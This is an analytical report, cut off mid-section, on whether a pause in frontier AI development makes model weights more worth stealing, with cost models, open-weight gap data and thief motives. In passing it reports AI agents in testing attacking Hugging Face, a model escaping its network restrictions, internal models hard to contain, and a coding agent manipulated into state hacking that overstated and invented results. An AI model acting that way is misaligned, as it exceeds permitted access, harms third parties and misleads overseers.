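# Theft of frontier AI model weights during a development pause

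## What are model weights, and what would a pause leave in place?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into numbers, does a very long series of multiplications and additions on them, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The code around them is comparatively short and much of its design is public, so the weights account for most of the difference between a capable model and a useless one. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computer chips can run the model, even without the developer's consent.

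A pause on AI development would stop the training of new frontier models (those at or near the highest capability at the time) for weeks or decades. Two leading companies delayed part of their own training in 2026, and researchers have drafted international agreements that go much further. None of these measures removes existing models, which stay on their owners' servers as files that a spy, a criminal or a disloyal employee can copy. Security researchers have written a good deal about protecting weights, and policy researchers about pausing, but few have asked how the two are related.

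### Why a huge training run ends in a small file

At the start of training, the weights are random numbers. The developer's chips feed the model a stretch of text, compare its guess at the next word with the actual next word, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. Developers repeat this over trillions of words in a stage called pretraining. Post-training follows, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the chips adjust the weights according to a score. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated process that sets hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, whose workings remain largely opaque to the people who built the model. A rival has to repeat the training or copy the file, because there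 is no blueprint from which to write the weights down.

Running the finished model is called inference. The weights no longer change, and the chips pass each new word through them once. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but may then run on a single cluster of a few chips.

Rough arithmetic with invented but realistic numbers shows why training takes far more computation than inference. A model might have one trillion weights and be trained on ten trillion words of text. Inference takes about two operations per weight for each word, one multiplication and one addition, or two trillion operations per word. Training takes about three times as many per word, because the chips must also calculate how to adjust every weight. Over ten trillion words, that comes to 6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). An Nvidia H100, a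 common AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so twenty thousand of them would need nearly three months to train the model. One H100 could do the arithmetic for a single word of output in about five thousandths of a second.

Memory is the tighter limit on inference. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights take up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. That matches the figure Barnett gives for the top open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for anyone to download. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so thirteen can hold the file and sixteen leave some memory to run the model. Developers do not generally publish the size of their closed models, but one five times as large would still need fewer than a hundred chips. One such cluster is enough to run the model, though serving millions of customers takes many. Longer training does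 not make the file bigger, because its size depends on the number of weights.

Copying a weights file leaves the original unchanged, so the only signs of theft are indirect, such as a record of who opened the file or an unusual burst of network traffic. The owner also has many copies to guard, because training, as Barnett points out, spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves intermediate versions. Barnett concludes that even a developer that deleted a model could not prove to a foreign government that every copy was gone, and calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". A treaty could order governments to destroy dangerous models, but no government could verify that the others had destroyed every copy.

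### Distillation and stolen know-how

Copying the weights file is one of several ways to profit from another developer's work. Another is distillation, in which a rival asks a model many questions through its public service and trains its own model on the answers. This transfers part of the original model's ability without giving the rival its weights. Unlike a thief of weights, the rival runs the risk that the developer might notice the traffic and cut it off. The rival also has to train a model on the answers, which a pause restricts, while stolen weights can be used without further training.

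The other neighbouring case is the theft of know-how, meaning the techniques and design choices that let a developer get more out of the same chips. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, reports that better algorithms halved about every eight months the computing power that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance between 2012 and 2023. Weights are a discrete file that a company can keep on a few guarded servers, but these insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and they can leak through a conversation or a screen that a visitor sees.

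RAND rates the security of weights and insights separately because they need such different protection. An earlier RAND report set out five security levels for weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add five for insights, along with a list of 44 ways an adversary might obtain insights. They suggest that an organisation could reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. Protecting insights still requires a suitable level of protection for the weights, because someone who has the weights can learn from them some of the techniques used to make them.

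For a thief during a pause, know-how and weights differ mostly in when they become useful. Know-how is useful in the next training run, so a pause that also applies to the thief removes much of its immediate use but leaves the weights as useful as before.

### Who has to stop

When a company delays training, only its own teams stop, and it can keep selling the models it has released. A national moratorium would stop every developer under one government but leave foreign rivals free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States, pausing alone, might have around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Both kinds of pause are one-sided, so a would-be thief abroad can still train its own models and may soon not need anyone else's.

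A verified international agreement would stop training in every country that joins, with inspections and chip monitoring so that each government can check on the others. If it holds, it is a binding pause that also keeps a would-be thief from training a better model. How far it binds depends on which countries join and whether they comply. Scher and colleagues think that even a deal between the United States and China, if not enforced elsewhere, would fail once the next closest developer caught up, likely within a couple of years.

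Whether people may keep running existing models is a separate decision. Barnett would allow it, partly because a halt that switched off the AI tools businesses already rely on would cost far more and meet more opposition. But this assumes that existing models are not "catastrophically dangerous", a term Barnett applies to any model that could cause catastrophic harm directly, substantially help to build a system that could, or be modified to do either. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to monitor inference too, even on small clusters, and Barnett doubts that they could. A later pause would therefore leave more capable models in place and weaken the case for letting everyone run them unmonitored.

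### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused development twice, first in the summer, after AI agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

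On 20 September, a model being tested got round its network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI again paused the training of its most advanced models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that this time the company also stopped all inference on its most capable models. Training and internal inference resumed on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. For those eleven days, OpenAI went further than most proposals for a pause would, since it idled existing models. But stopping inference does not delete a model's weights. Nothing in the reports suggests that OpenAI deleted any, and it had good reason to keep them for the restart.

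On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic also paused model launches and, as an experiment, will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Its current models remain available to customers, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

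Six weeks is a long delay by the industry's standards, though short by those of a treaty. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage on the delay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A commenter on that post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would now spend its chips on post-training, which outsiders cannot easily determine. Even taken at face value, a delay to pretraining leaves a company free to keep improving its existing models, so the stored weights may become more capable during the pause. Amodei does not regard the delay as a step towards a general halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

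### Two plans for a longer pause

The most detailed draft plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian organisation where Barnett and Scher and colleagues work. They published it in November 2025. It aims to prevent superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until somebody knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the halt and bring in other countries over time. The two would be the first members of an executive council that acts only by unanimous consent.

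The draft works mainly by limiting computing power, and MIRI's *Summary* describes the limits article by article. Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be banned, and runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Additional training of an existing model would be capped at 10²³ FLOP, so the ban would stop a thief from legally training stolen weights much further, but not from running them. Owners of any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it into a monitored facility. (The trillion-weight model in the example above also needs 16 chips.) Other articles cover tracking of new chips, limits on research into more efficient training, protection for whistleblowers and, as a last resort, cyber or military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence.

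The training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is well below what developers have already used. By 2025, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit, and Scher and colleagues estimate that even DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, used around 4 × 10²⁴. Their agreement would let people keep using current AI, so when it took effect, the world would have a stock of models that no signatory could lawfully train again by the same methods. The advantage of these models over those trained within the limit would shrink if better algorithms made smaller runs more productive. Scher and colleagues expect this to happen at least until an agreement is in force, and the research limits are meant to slow it down afterwards.

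*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes a slowdown more than a halt. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released it in July 2026 as a recommendation in the form of a scenario, in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a "verified slowdown" between the two countries, with several companies in several countries scaling up slowly. Research on aligning and controlling AI would continue under the treaty, as *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains. AI would also keep spreading through the economy, so widely that by the mid-2030s of the scenario only 8% of Americans are in paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

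Under Plan A, companies keep producing stronger models at a controlled pace, and each new model makes older weights less worth stealing. Under MIRI's agreement, the best weights might stay the best for years. Only a few companies would have them, and everyone else would have promised not to train their own, which could increase the motive to steal them.

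## Does a pause make a stolen model worth more?

A stolen model keeps its value until the thief can get an equally good one another way. A pause extends that period only if it also stops training by the thief and by anyone else whose models the thief could use instead. Nobody appears to have published estimates of this effect, so the calculation below is original and uses illustrative inputs.

### What a thief stands to gain

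Suppose that a thief weighs gains against costs and makes an attempt only if

p·V − C − E > 0

Here p is the chance of success, V the value of the model to the thief, C the cost of the attempt, and E the expected penalty, meaning the harm that discovery would bring multiplied by its probability. A pause may also change p, because it gives companies time to improve their security, but the effect on V is easier to see if everything else stays the same. V is

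V = v(1 − e^(−rH))/r

The thief gains v for each year of having the stolen model instead of the next best one. H is the model's useful life, the number of years it stays better than anything else the thief could use. The discount rate, r, makes later gains count for less. At r = 0.1, a gain a year away counts for about 10% less than the same gain today. Without discounting, V would be v times H.

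In a race, a stolen model's useful life equals the lead, which is the time a rival would need to match the model by its own training. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months, so nine months is a reasonable starting figure. H is then 0.75 years and V is 0.72v. Now suppose the thief's country joins a three-year pause and the theft takes place on the first day. The country's developers make no progress for three years and then need the same nine months to catch up. H rises to 3.75 years and V to 3.13v, about 4.3 times its value in a race.

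| Situation | Useful life (H) | Value (V) | Multiple of the race value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 9 months | 0.72v | 1 |
| One-sided pause, thief's country still training | 9 months | 0.72v | 1 |
| Binding pause of six weeks | 10.4 months | 0.83v | 1.15 |
| Binding pause of three years | 3.75 years | 3.13v | 4.3 |
| Binding pause of ten years | 10.75 years | 6.59v | 9.1 |
| Permanent binding pause | no limit | 10v | 13.8 |

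A pause makes model weights more worth stealing if it also binds the thief. The added value grows with the length of the pause, up to a limit set by discounting. A one-sided pause does not add value, because the rival's own training catches up with the stolen model after nine months whether or not the victim pauses.

The company delays of 2026 were one-sided, and they would have raised V little even if they had applied to every developer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated for the AI Futures Project that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days while research continues, and added that this was probably a slight underestimate. If rivals lost the same two or three days, V would rise by only about 1%.

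The multiple also depends on the length of the lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that tighter export controls and action against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. With a two-year lead, a stolen model is worth 1.81v in a race and 3.93v under a three-year binding pause, a little over twice as much. A long lead makes theft attractive even without a pause, so the pause adds proportionally less.

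Whether a higher V persuades a thief to try depends on how close the thief already was to trying. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, guesses that another state might pay $100 million or more for a frontier model. If V is $100 million in a race, a three-year binding pause raises it to about $433 million. A thief with a 20% chance of success and $60 million in costs and expected penalties would lose an average of $40 million by trying in a race, but gain about $27 million during the pause. An intelligence service that values the model at several billion dollars would try in either case, but the pause would affect how much effort it makes.

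### Effort and the routes that remain

Commey's model of withheld AI comes closest to describing that choice of effort. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks when keeping a dangerous model closed slows down attackers more than defenders. A well-resourced attacker can obtain a comparable model through independent development, theft, leakage, distillation, access bought from intermediaries or somebody else's release. Each route has a rate, the rates add up, and the attacker takes whichever route delivers first. Effort raises the total rate at increasing cost. The best level of effort, e, satisfies

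c·e = v·k/(b + k·e + r)²

where b is the rate at which a substitute would arrive without any special effort, k is how much effort speeds things up, and c sets the cost of effort. Commey does not consider pauses, but a binding pause would lower b by shutting down the attacker's own training. Since b is in the denominator, a lower b means more effort.

For a rough sense of scale, suppose v, k and c are 1, r is 0.1, and all effort goes into theft. If a binding pause raises the expected wait without effort from nine months to 3.75 years, the best level of effort rises by a factor of 2.4, from 0.32 to 0.77. The attacker gets a comparable model later than in a race, after nearly twelve months on average instead of about seven. But theft becomes its main route to the model, with the chance of getting it that way rising from 20% to 74%.

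Closing any other route to a capable model has a similar effect. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's delay, RogerDearnaley suggests that American companies have made distillation much harder for Chinese developers, and that this strengthens the case for guarding the weights, because developers who can no longer distil a model may try to steal it instead. A ban on large training runs would close a more important route than distillation.

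### One theft instead of five

In a race, a thief who wants to keep up with the frontier must steal repeatedly. Five successful thefts at nine-month intervals cover 3.75 years and are together worth 3.13v, the same as one theft on the first day of a three-year binding pause. Each extra theft costs money and gives the victim another chance to notice.

Most attempts may fail, which would narrow the difference. Suppose that a thief can make one attempt every nine months, each with a 20% chance of success. In a race, five attempts have a total expected value of 0.63v, because each stolen model is outdated after nine months. During the pause, the thief can stop after the first success. The thief then makes 3.4 attempts on average, a third fewer than in the race, and can expect 1.39v, about 2.2 times as much. The multiple is lower than 4.3 because a thief who succeeds late has less of the pause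 left to benefit from the model.

A persistent intruder who expected to steal every new model from one company would gain less if only that company paused. After nine months, the intruder's own developers have caught up, and the paused company has nothing newer to take. Other companies that kept training would still be worth stealing from.

A pause also changes the best time to steal a model. Banerjee notes that a developer might tighten security so much after one theft that attackers get only "one chance", but also thinks it quite possible that they would get many. In a race, a thief with one chance has a reason to wait, because next year's model will be better. That reason disappears on the first day of a long binding pause, since no better model is coming soon and each month of waiting leaves the thief less time to use the current one. The reason returns near the end of the pause, when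 a thief already inside the network might do better to wait for the first new model.

### How close are the free models?

A criminal group, or a country without much of an AI industry, would download a substitute for a stolen model rather than train one. For such a thief, the stolen model's useful life in a race is the time until an open-weight model catches up, which is less than nine months.

The most recent measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka. For each major open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on a capability index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed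 model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several flagship open-weight releases since 2024 had trailed by roughly two to six months at launch, including Llama 3.1 405B by 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 by 130.

Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May that open-weight models had lagged by four months on average since January. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the gap at about six months and describes it as stable for several years. The gap also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai, led the open-weight field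 in cyber capabilities in October but only matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in the same field, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A thief who wants a model for hacking therefore gets a longer head start than the overall gap.

All of these figures describe past gaps, but a thief needs to know how long open-weight models will take to match today's frontier. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. Raschka also compares only public models and points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. That may partly explain why Amodei's figure for the lead over China is so much longer than the three months Raschka measured for a Chinese model. Nine months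 is near the upper end of what the evidence supports for released models, and may be too short for unreleased ones.

With a useful life of 93 days, V in a race is 0.25v. If a three-year binding pause also halts open-weight development, V rises to 2.78v, 11 times as much. If open-weight developers carry on, V stays at 0.25v and nobody gains a new reason to steal. For a thief without a laboratory, whether open-weight developers stop matters more than whether its own government has signed an agreement to pause.

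The more thorough plans would stop most open-weight progress without a separate rule. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, all open-weight models released in December 2025 or January 2026, each took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, at least four times what the MIRI draft would allow. The draft's tighter limit on further training of existing models would restrict attempts to improve them by distillation. Astral Codex Ten observes that the few people who have proposed policies incompatible with open weights regard the loss of open models as collateral damage. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which sets out the capabilities governments would need to enforce a halt, explicitly lists limits on the release of open models alongside better security for weights.

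Even without a pause, free models may become a weaker substitute for a stolen one. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese developers seemed to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models to themselves, although at least one very strong Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has come out since.

A ban on training would not by itself stop a developer from publishing a model it already had. If one company released weights equal to the best closed ones, nobody would have a reason to steal the closed ones. But the release would also give every criminal access to capabilities that a theft might have given to only a few, so a government worried about theft would be unlikely to choose this remedy.

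The small gap also limits v. Epoch AI put the average difference between open and closed models in the first months of 2026 at 8 points on its index, similar to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. If a pause froze a gap of that size, thieves could keep the advantage for years, but each year might be worth fairly little. The multiples in the table show how much a pause raises the value of a theft, but if that value is small to begin with, even a large multiple of it can be less than the cost of a serious break-in.

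### Do stolen weights soon go stale?

In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center and led its study of weight security, was asked whether weights lose their value once the next generation of models overtakes them. Nevo said it depends on what the attacker wants. In a contest between countries over who has the most capable AI, newer models matter, but a theft might still give the attacker "years of advantage" over where it would otherwise have been. Nevo worried more about misuse, because someone who can use a model to do something terrible can still do it a few months later, when the company has a better one.

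The claim about years of advantage is hard to reconcile with the measured gaps. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly warns that a thief could wipe out "potentially years of technological advantage". Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released just before Nevo's interview came out, was 71 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure, and anyone with enough chips could have used it. A theft might save a country years of learning to train such models itself. In a race, it would rarely keep that country ahead of freely downloadable models for years, though it could under a long binding pause.

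Nevo's point about misuse is stronger. Someone who wants a model for one destructive purpose only needs it to be good enough for that purpose. For that thief, the model's useful life ends when an equally suitable model becomes freely available, or when defenders close the weakness it could exploit. In a race, open-weight models may reach the same level within months of the theft. A binding pause set at the right moment could keep that capability out of the open for years, which is a large part of its purpose. During those years, stealing one of the few models above the threshold would be among the only ways to get it.

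Banerjee is more sceptical about whether anyone could make money from the weights and gives three reasons:

- If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, a frontier model is worth little more than a free one.
- A thief could not profitably sell access to the public, because companies such as OpenAI have far more chips and lower costs. If the stolen model was unreleased, its owner could release its best model and undercut the thief.
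- The weights reveal the model's architecture but little else about how to build the next one.

A binding pause would overturn the first reason if it stopped open-weight progress. The second would remain mostly intact, since the original developer could still sell access more cheaply to anyone it was willing to serve. That would leave a thief with buyers whom the developer refuses or who need to hide what they are doing from it. The third reason would matter less, because a buyer who obeys the pause would not be building a next model. Resale would therefore become more attractive, though mainly for sales to a narrow group of customers.

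Training costs also affect how much stolen weights are worth. Nevo cited estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing closed models at hundreds of millions of dollars. In a race, these costs limit what a state with enough chips and engineers would pay for stolen weights, since it could train a comparable model instead and lose only time. A binding pause removes that limit by preventing the state from training its own model.

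### Is a year with the model worth the same in a pause?

The calculation so far assumes that v is the same in a race and in a pause, which may be its weakest assumption. In a race, a few months with a better model could decide who builds the next one first. Banerjee sees the clearest value in stealing a model before its release if it can speed up AI research. A country that stole a model able to make its research five times faster could overtake the country it stole from. Under a binding pause, a thief that obeys the training limits loses this benefit and keeps only the others, such as using the model for hacking or weapons research. In a three-year pause, the motive would be lower than in a race only if v fell to less than 23% of its race value. Such a fall is conceivable for a government that cares mostly about winning the race, but less likely for a criminal, who was never in the race,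 or for a government that secretly continues its research and keeps the benefit.

The strength of the models at the start of the pause also affects v. In the benchmark case of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of when to pause during a period of very rapid AI progress, a month's pause reduces total risk at the start of the period but increases it after about month 16. By then, the existing AI model is already dangerous, and people remain exposed to it during the pause. The paper covers exposure in general, but the same logic applies to theft.

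### Patches, secret research and doubts about the pause

A pause also gives defenders time. If the thief wants the model for finding software flaws, each flaw that someone else fixes makes the model less useful. Defenders can fix flaws quickly. Anthropic reported in May that Firefox's developers, with access to the company's Mythos Preview model, had fixed more security bugs in the previous month than in all of 2025. In Commey's model, a head start for selected defenders helps only if they put protection in place before attackers get a substitute, so protection that arrives after a theft is too late to prevent the first attacks.

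Suppose fixes halve the yearly benefit of a stolen model every year. V is then 0.57v in a race and 1.20v in a three-year binding pause, which is 2.1 times as much instead of 4.3 times. This assumption applies mainly to hacking, because software companies can send a patch to millions of machines overnight, but nobody can protect a population against a new disease that way. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences can keep pace with every dangerous use. Even for software, they expect a period when AI can carry out attacks but has not yet helped to secure all the important systems.

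Secret research would also shorten a stolen model's useful life. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The example model in the previous section took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, sixty times the limit in their agreement. If research continued at its historical pace, a run within the limit could match that model after about 3.7 years. A covert project that hid a run of 10²⁵ FLOP could do so after about 1.6 years. The project would then have no more use for the stolen weights, so V would be about twice its value in a race.

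These estimates probably overstate how productive secret research would be. The historical pace reflects the work of the whole field, with open publication and plenty of chips for experiments, and a small hidden team would have neither. A single discovery could still bring a large gain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Limits on research, which Scher and colleagues consider essential to a lasting halt, would have the drawback of extending the useful life of any weights stolen before or during it.

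Thieves cannot know how long a pause will last. Scher and colleagues want theirs to continue until researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, but they accept that countries outside it or covert projects inside it could make it fail much earlier. A thief who thought the pause equally likely to collapse after six months or to last a full three years would value the model at 2.15v, about three times its value in a race. One who expected a collapse within weeks would have little more reason to steal than before the pause. Inspections that convinced governments the pause would hold could also convince thieves, who would then be willing to pay more for a copy.

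## Who would want the weights, and could they use them unseen?

Few thieves would steal a model just to save on usage fees. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI charges $3 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, one of its open-weight models, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a figure from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre of about £65 for one full AI attempt to break into a simulated company network.

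But paid access comes with conditions. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests, and can monitor how customers use it and cut them off. Someone who has the weights avoids these controls. Banerjee points out that thieves could retrain a stolen model until it no longer refuses, then use it for mass surveillance, bioterrorism or weapons development. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

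An open-weight model offers much the same freedom legally and at no charge, so a thief gains only the abilities that the stolen model has and the best open one lacks. That advantage may be small in office work. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on one test of such work, though Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* acknowledged that the model trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol overall.

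The strongest closed models were much better at hacking than Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American government assessment of Kimi K3 that tested whether models could turn 41 recent flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its own choosing, while the most capable closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through, Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts and the strongest closed models in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of those models, but a thief could also run them without the safeguards.

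### States with and without their own frontier models

Chinese developers are within months of the frontier, so stolen weights would give China's government only a short-lived gain in ability unless a binding pause froze the gap. The government might care more about the secrecy of running its own copy. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators convinced Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive security tests, and had it do 80 to 90% of the tactical work in attacks on about thirty organisations. With their own copy of the weights, they would have needed no cover story, and Anthropic would have had no traffic to examine. They would still have had to check the output by hand because the model, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, overstated its findings and invented some results.

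A smaller state may want a model that nobody can take away. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, and switched both models off for all its customers. The shutdown came as a surprise to companies and public bodies in allied countries that had been using them. Most of those countries cannot train a replacement. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China account for about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and say that staying at the frontier becomes two to three and a half times as expensive every year.

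The June episode suggests that the market for stolen weights extends beyond the countries racing to build human-level AI, which Banerjee assumes would be the only buyers. A defence ministry that relies on a foreign model to find flaws in its own networks also has a reason to want a copy. But most such governments have safer options. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiating guarantees of access, using open-weight models as a hedge, and pooling resources regionally. An ally caught with stolen weights would be unlikely to get those guarantees.

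A state's motive to steal weights would depend on the terms of a pause as much as on its length. Under Plan A, everyone in the world would have access to models trained within the deal, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). A state could use the best models openly, so it would steal one mainly to use it without being watched. A pause with no promise of access would make excluded states wait longer for the best models.

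### Criminals and would-be publishers

Criminals have less to gain than states. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations in the government tests, so a gang can already download a model that will try to hack. The gang may not need a better one, since the AI-run campaigns observed so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Stolen weights would be more useful to a group that wants flaws nobody else has found. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had independently found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. A criminal with such a model could sell or use the flaws for as long as they stayed unpatched. Someone trying to make a biological weapon might also want a stronger model with its safeguards removed, and would need to use it only once.

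Someone who wants to publish the weights has the simplest task, because they need no chips or engineers and have to hide only their identity. Banerjee imagines activists who believe that all models should be open, but thinks such groups are very unlikely to steal weights unless AI makes attack far easier than defence. States would probably not publish, because revealing that they had stolen an American model would harm their diplomatic relations. A pause could lead more people to want to publish weights, since it would leave the best models with a few companies and forbid everyone else to catch up.

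If the weights were published, every other kind of thief could get them too. Barnett thinks authorities might still be able to stop the weights from spreading if only a limited group had them, though it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made further copies. After thousands of downloads, authorities could no longer contain them.

### Why unreleased models matter most

A thief who fails to steal a released model can still pay for access to it or wait for an open-weight equivalent, but neither option exists for an unreleased model. The gap between companies' internal and public models now appears to be wide. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones. It also reported that the companies had found these models hard to contain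 or control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

The clearest evidence of such models' value came on 5 December, when the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government first and are withholding the methods and the names of the algorithms. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). Intelligence services spend heavily on reading other countries' encrypted messages, so a model that can find such weaknesses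 would interest them even if it did nothing else well.

The companies see no immediate threat to the public from the findings and say that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. The Financial Times reported that the research does not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026). A spy who wanted only these results would do better to steal the researchers' notes, which are smaller than the weights and need no chips. The weights would be more useful for making discoveries that nobody has written down yet.

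Stolen weights would become less valuable for codebreaking as the world changed its cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027, but many organisations will take longer, and a spy agency that has recorded encrypted traffic can try to decrypt it years later. Patches shorten the useful life of a model stolen for hacking, but they can't protect messages that someone has already intercepted.

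A pause on training does not require companies to release the models they already have, and a pause on launches, like Anthropic's, deliberately holds stronger models back. Under either kind of pause, outsiders could be left with no way to get the world's most capable model except by stealing it. The AI Futures Project recommends limiting the gap between the models companies use internally and those they release, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an otherwise critical review, welcomes the proposal. A smaller gap would make theft less rewarding, but releasing a model to discourage thieves makes little sense if it was held back because it is dangerous.

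### A stolen model as a research team

Unreleased models are also the ones most likely to speed up AI research. A government that secretly continued its research during a pause could use such a model to write code, design experiments, analyse results and suggest more efficient training methods. Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone, which most proposals for a pause would leave legal.

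A stolen model would also get round one of the better defences against secret projects. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited them into a hidden programme would risk detection. Inspectors could track these researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI can do the research, because a project with a stolen model would need fewer people and might manage without well-known researchers.

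Banerjee suggests that if a company had trained its model on internal documents, a thief could extract the company's secret techniques by asking the model for them. A commenter on the post doubted that current models contain such information, or that prompting would get it out.

Research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Suppose a covert project would take ten years without AI help, with half the time spent on thinking and programming and half on waiting for experiments. If a stolen model made the thinking and programming five times faster, the project would take six years. Even if that work took no time, the project would still take five. Running the model would also use chips that the experiments need.

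### How many chips does a stolen model need?

Nobody outside the companies knows what it takes to run their internal models, but Kimi K3 is a good stand-in. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 terabytes, or little more than half a byte each. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, reports that the model's developer, Moonshot, recommends 64 or more accelerators (AI chips) in "supernode" configurations, in which fast links let many chips work as one machine.

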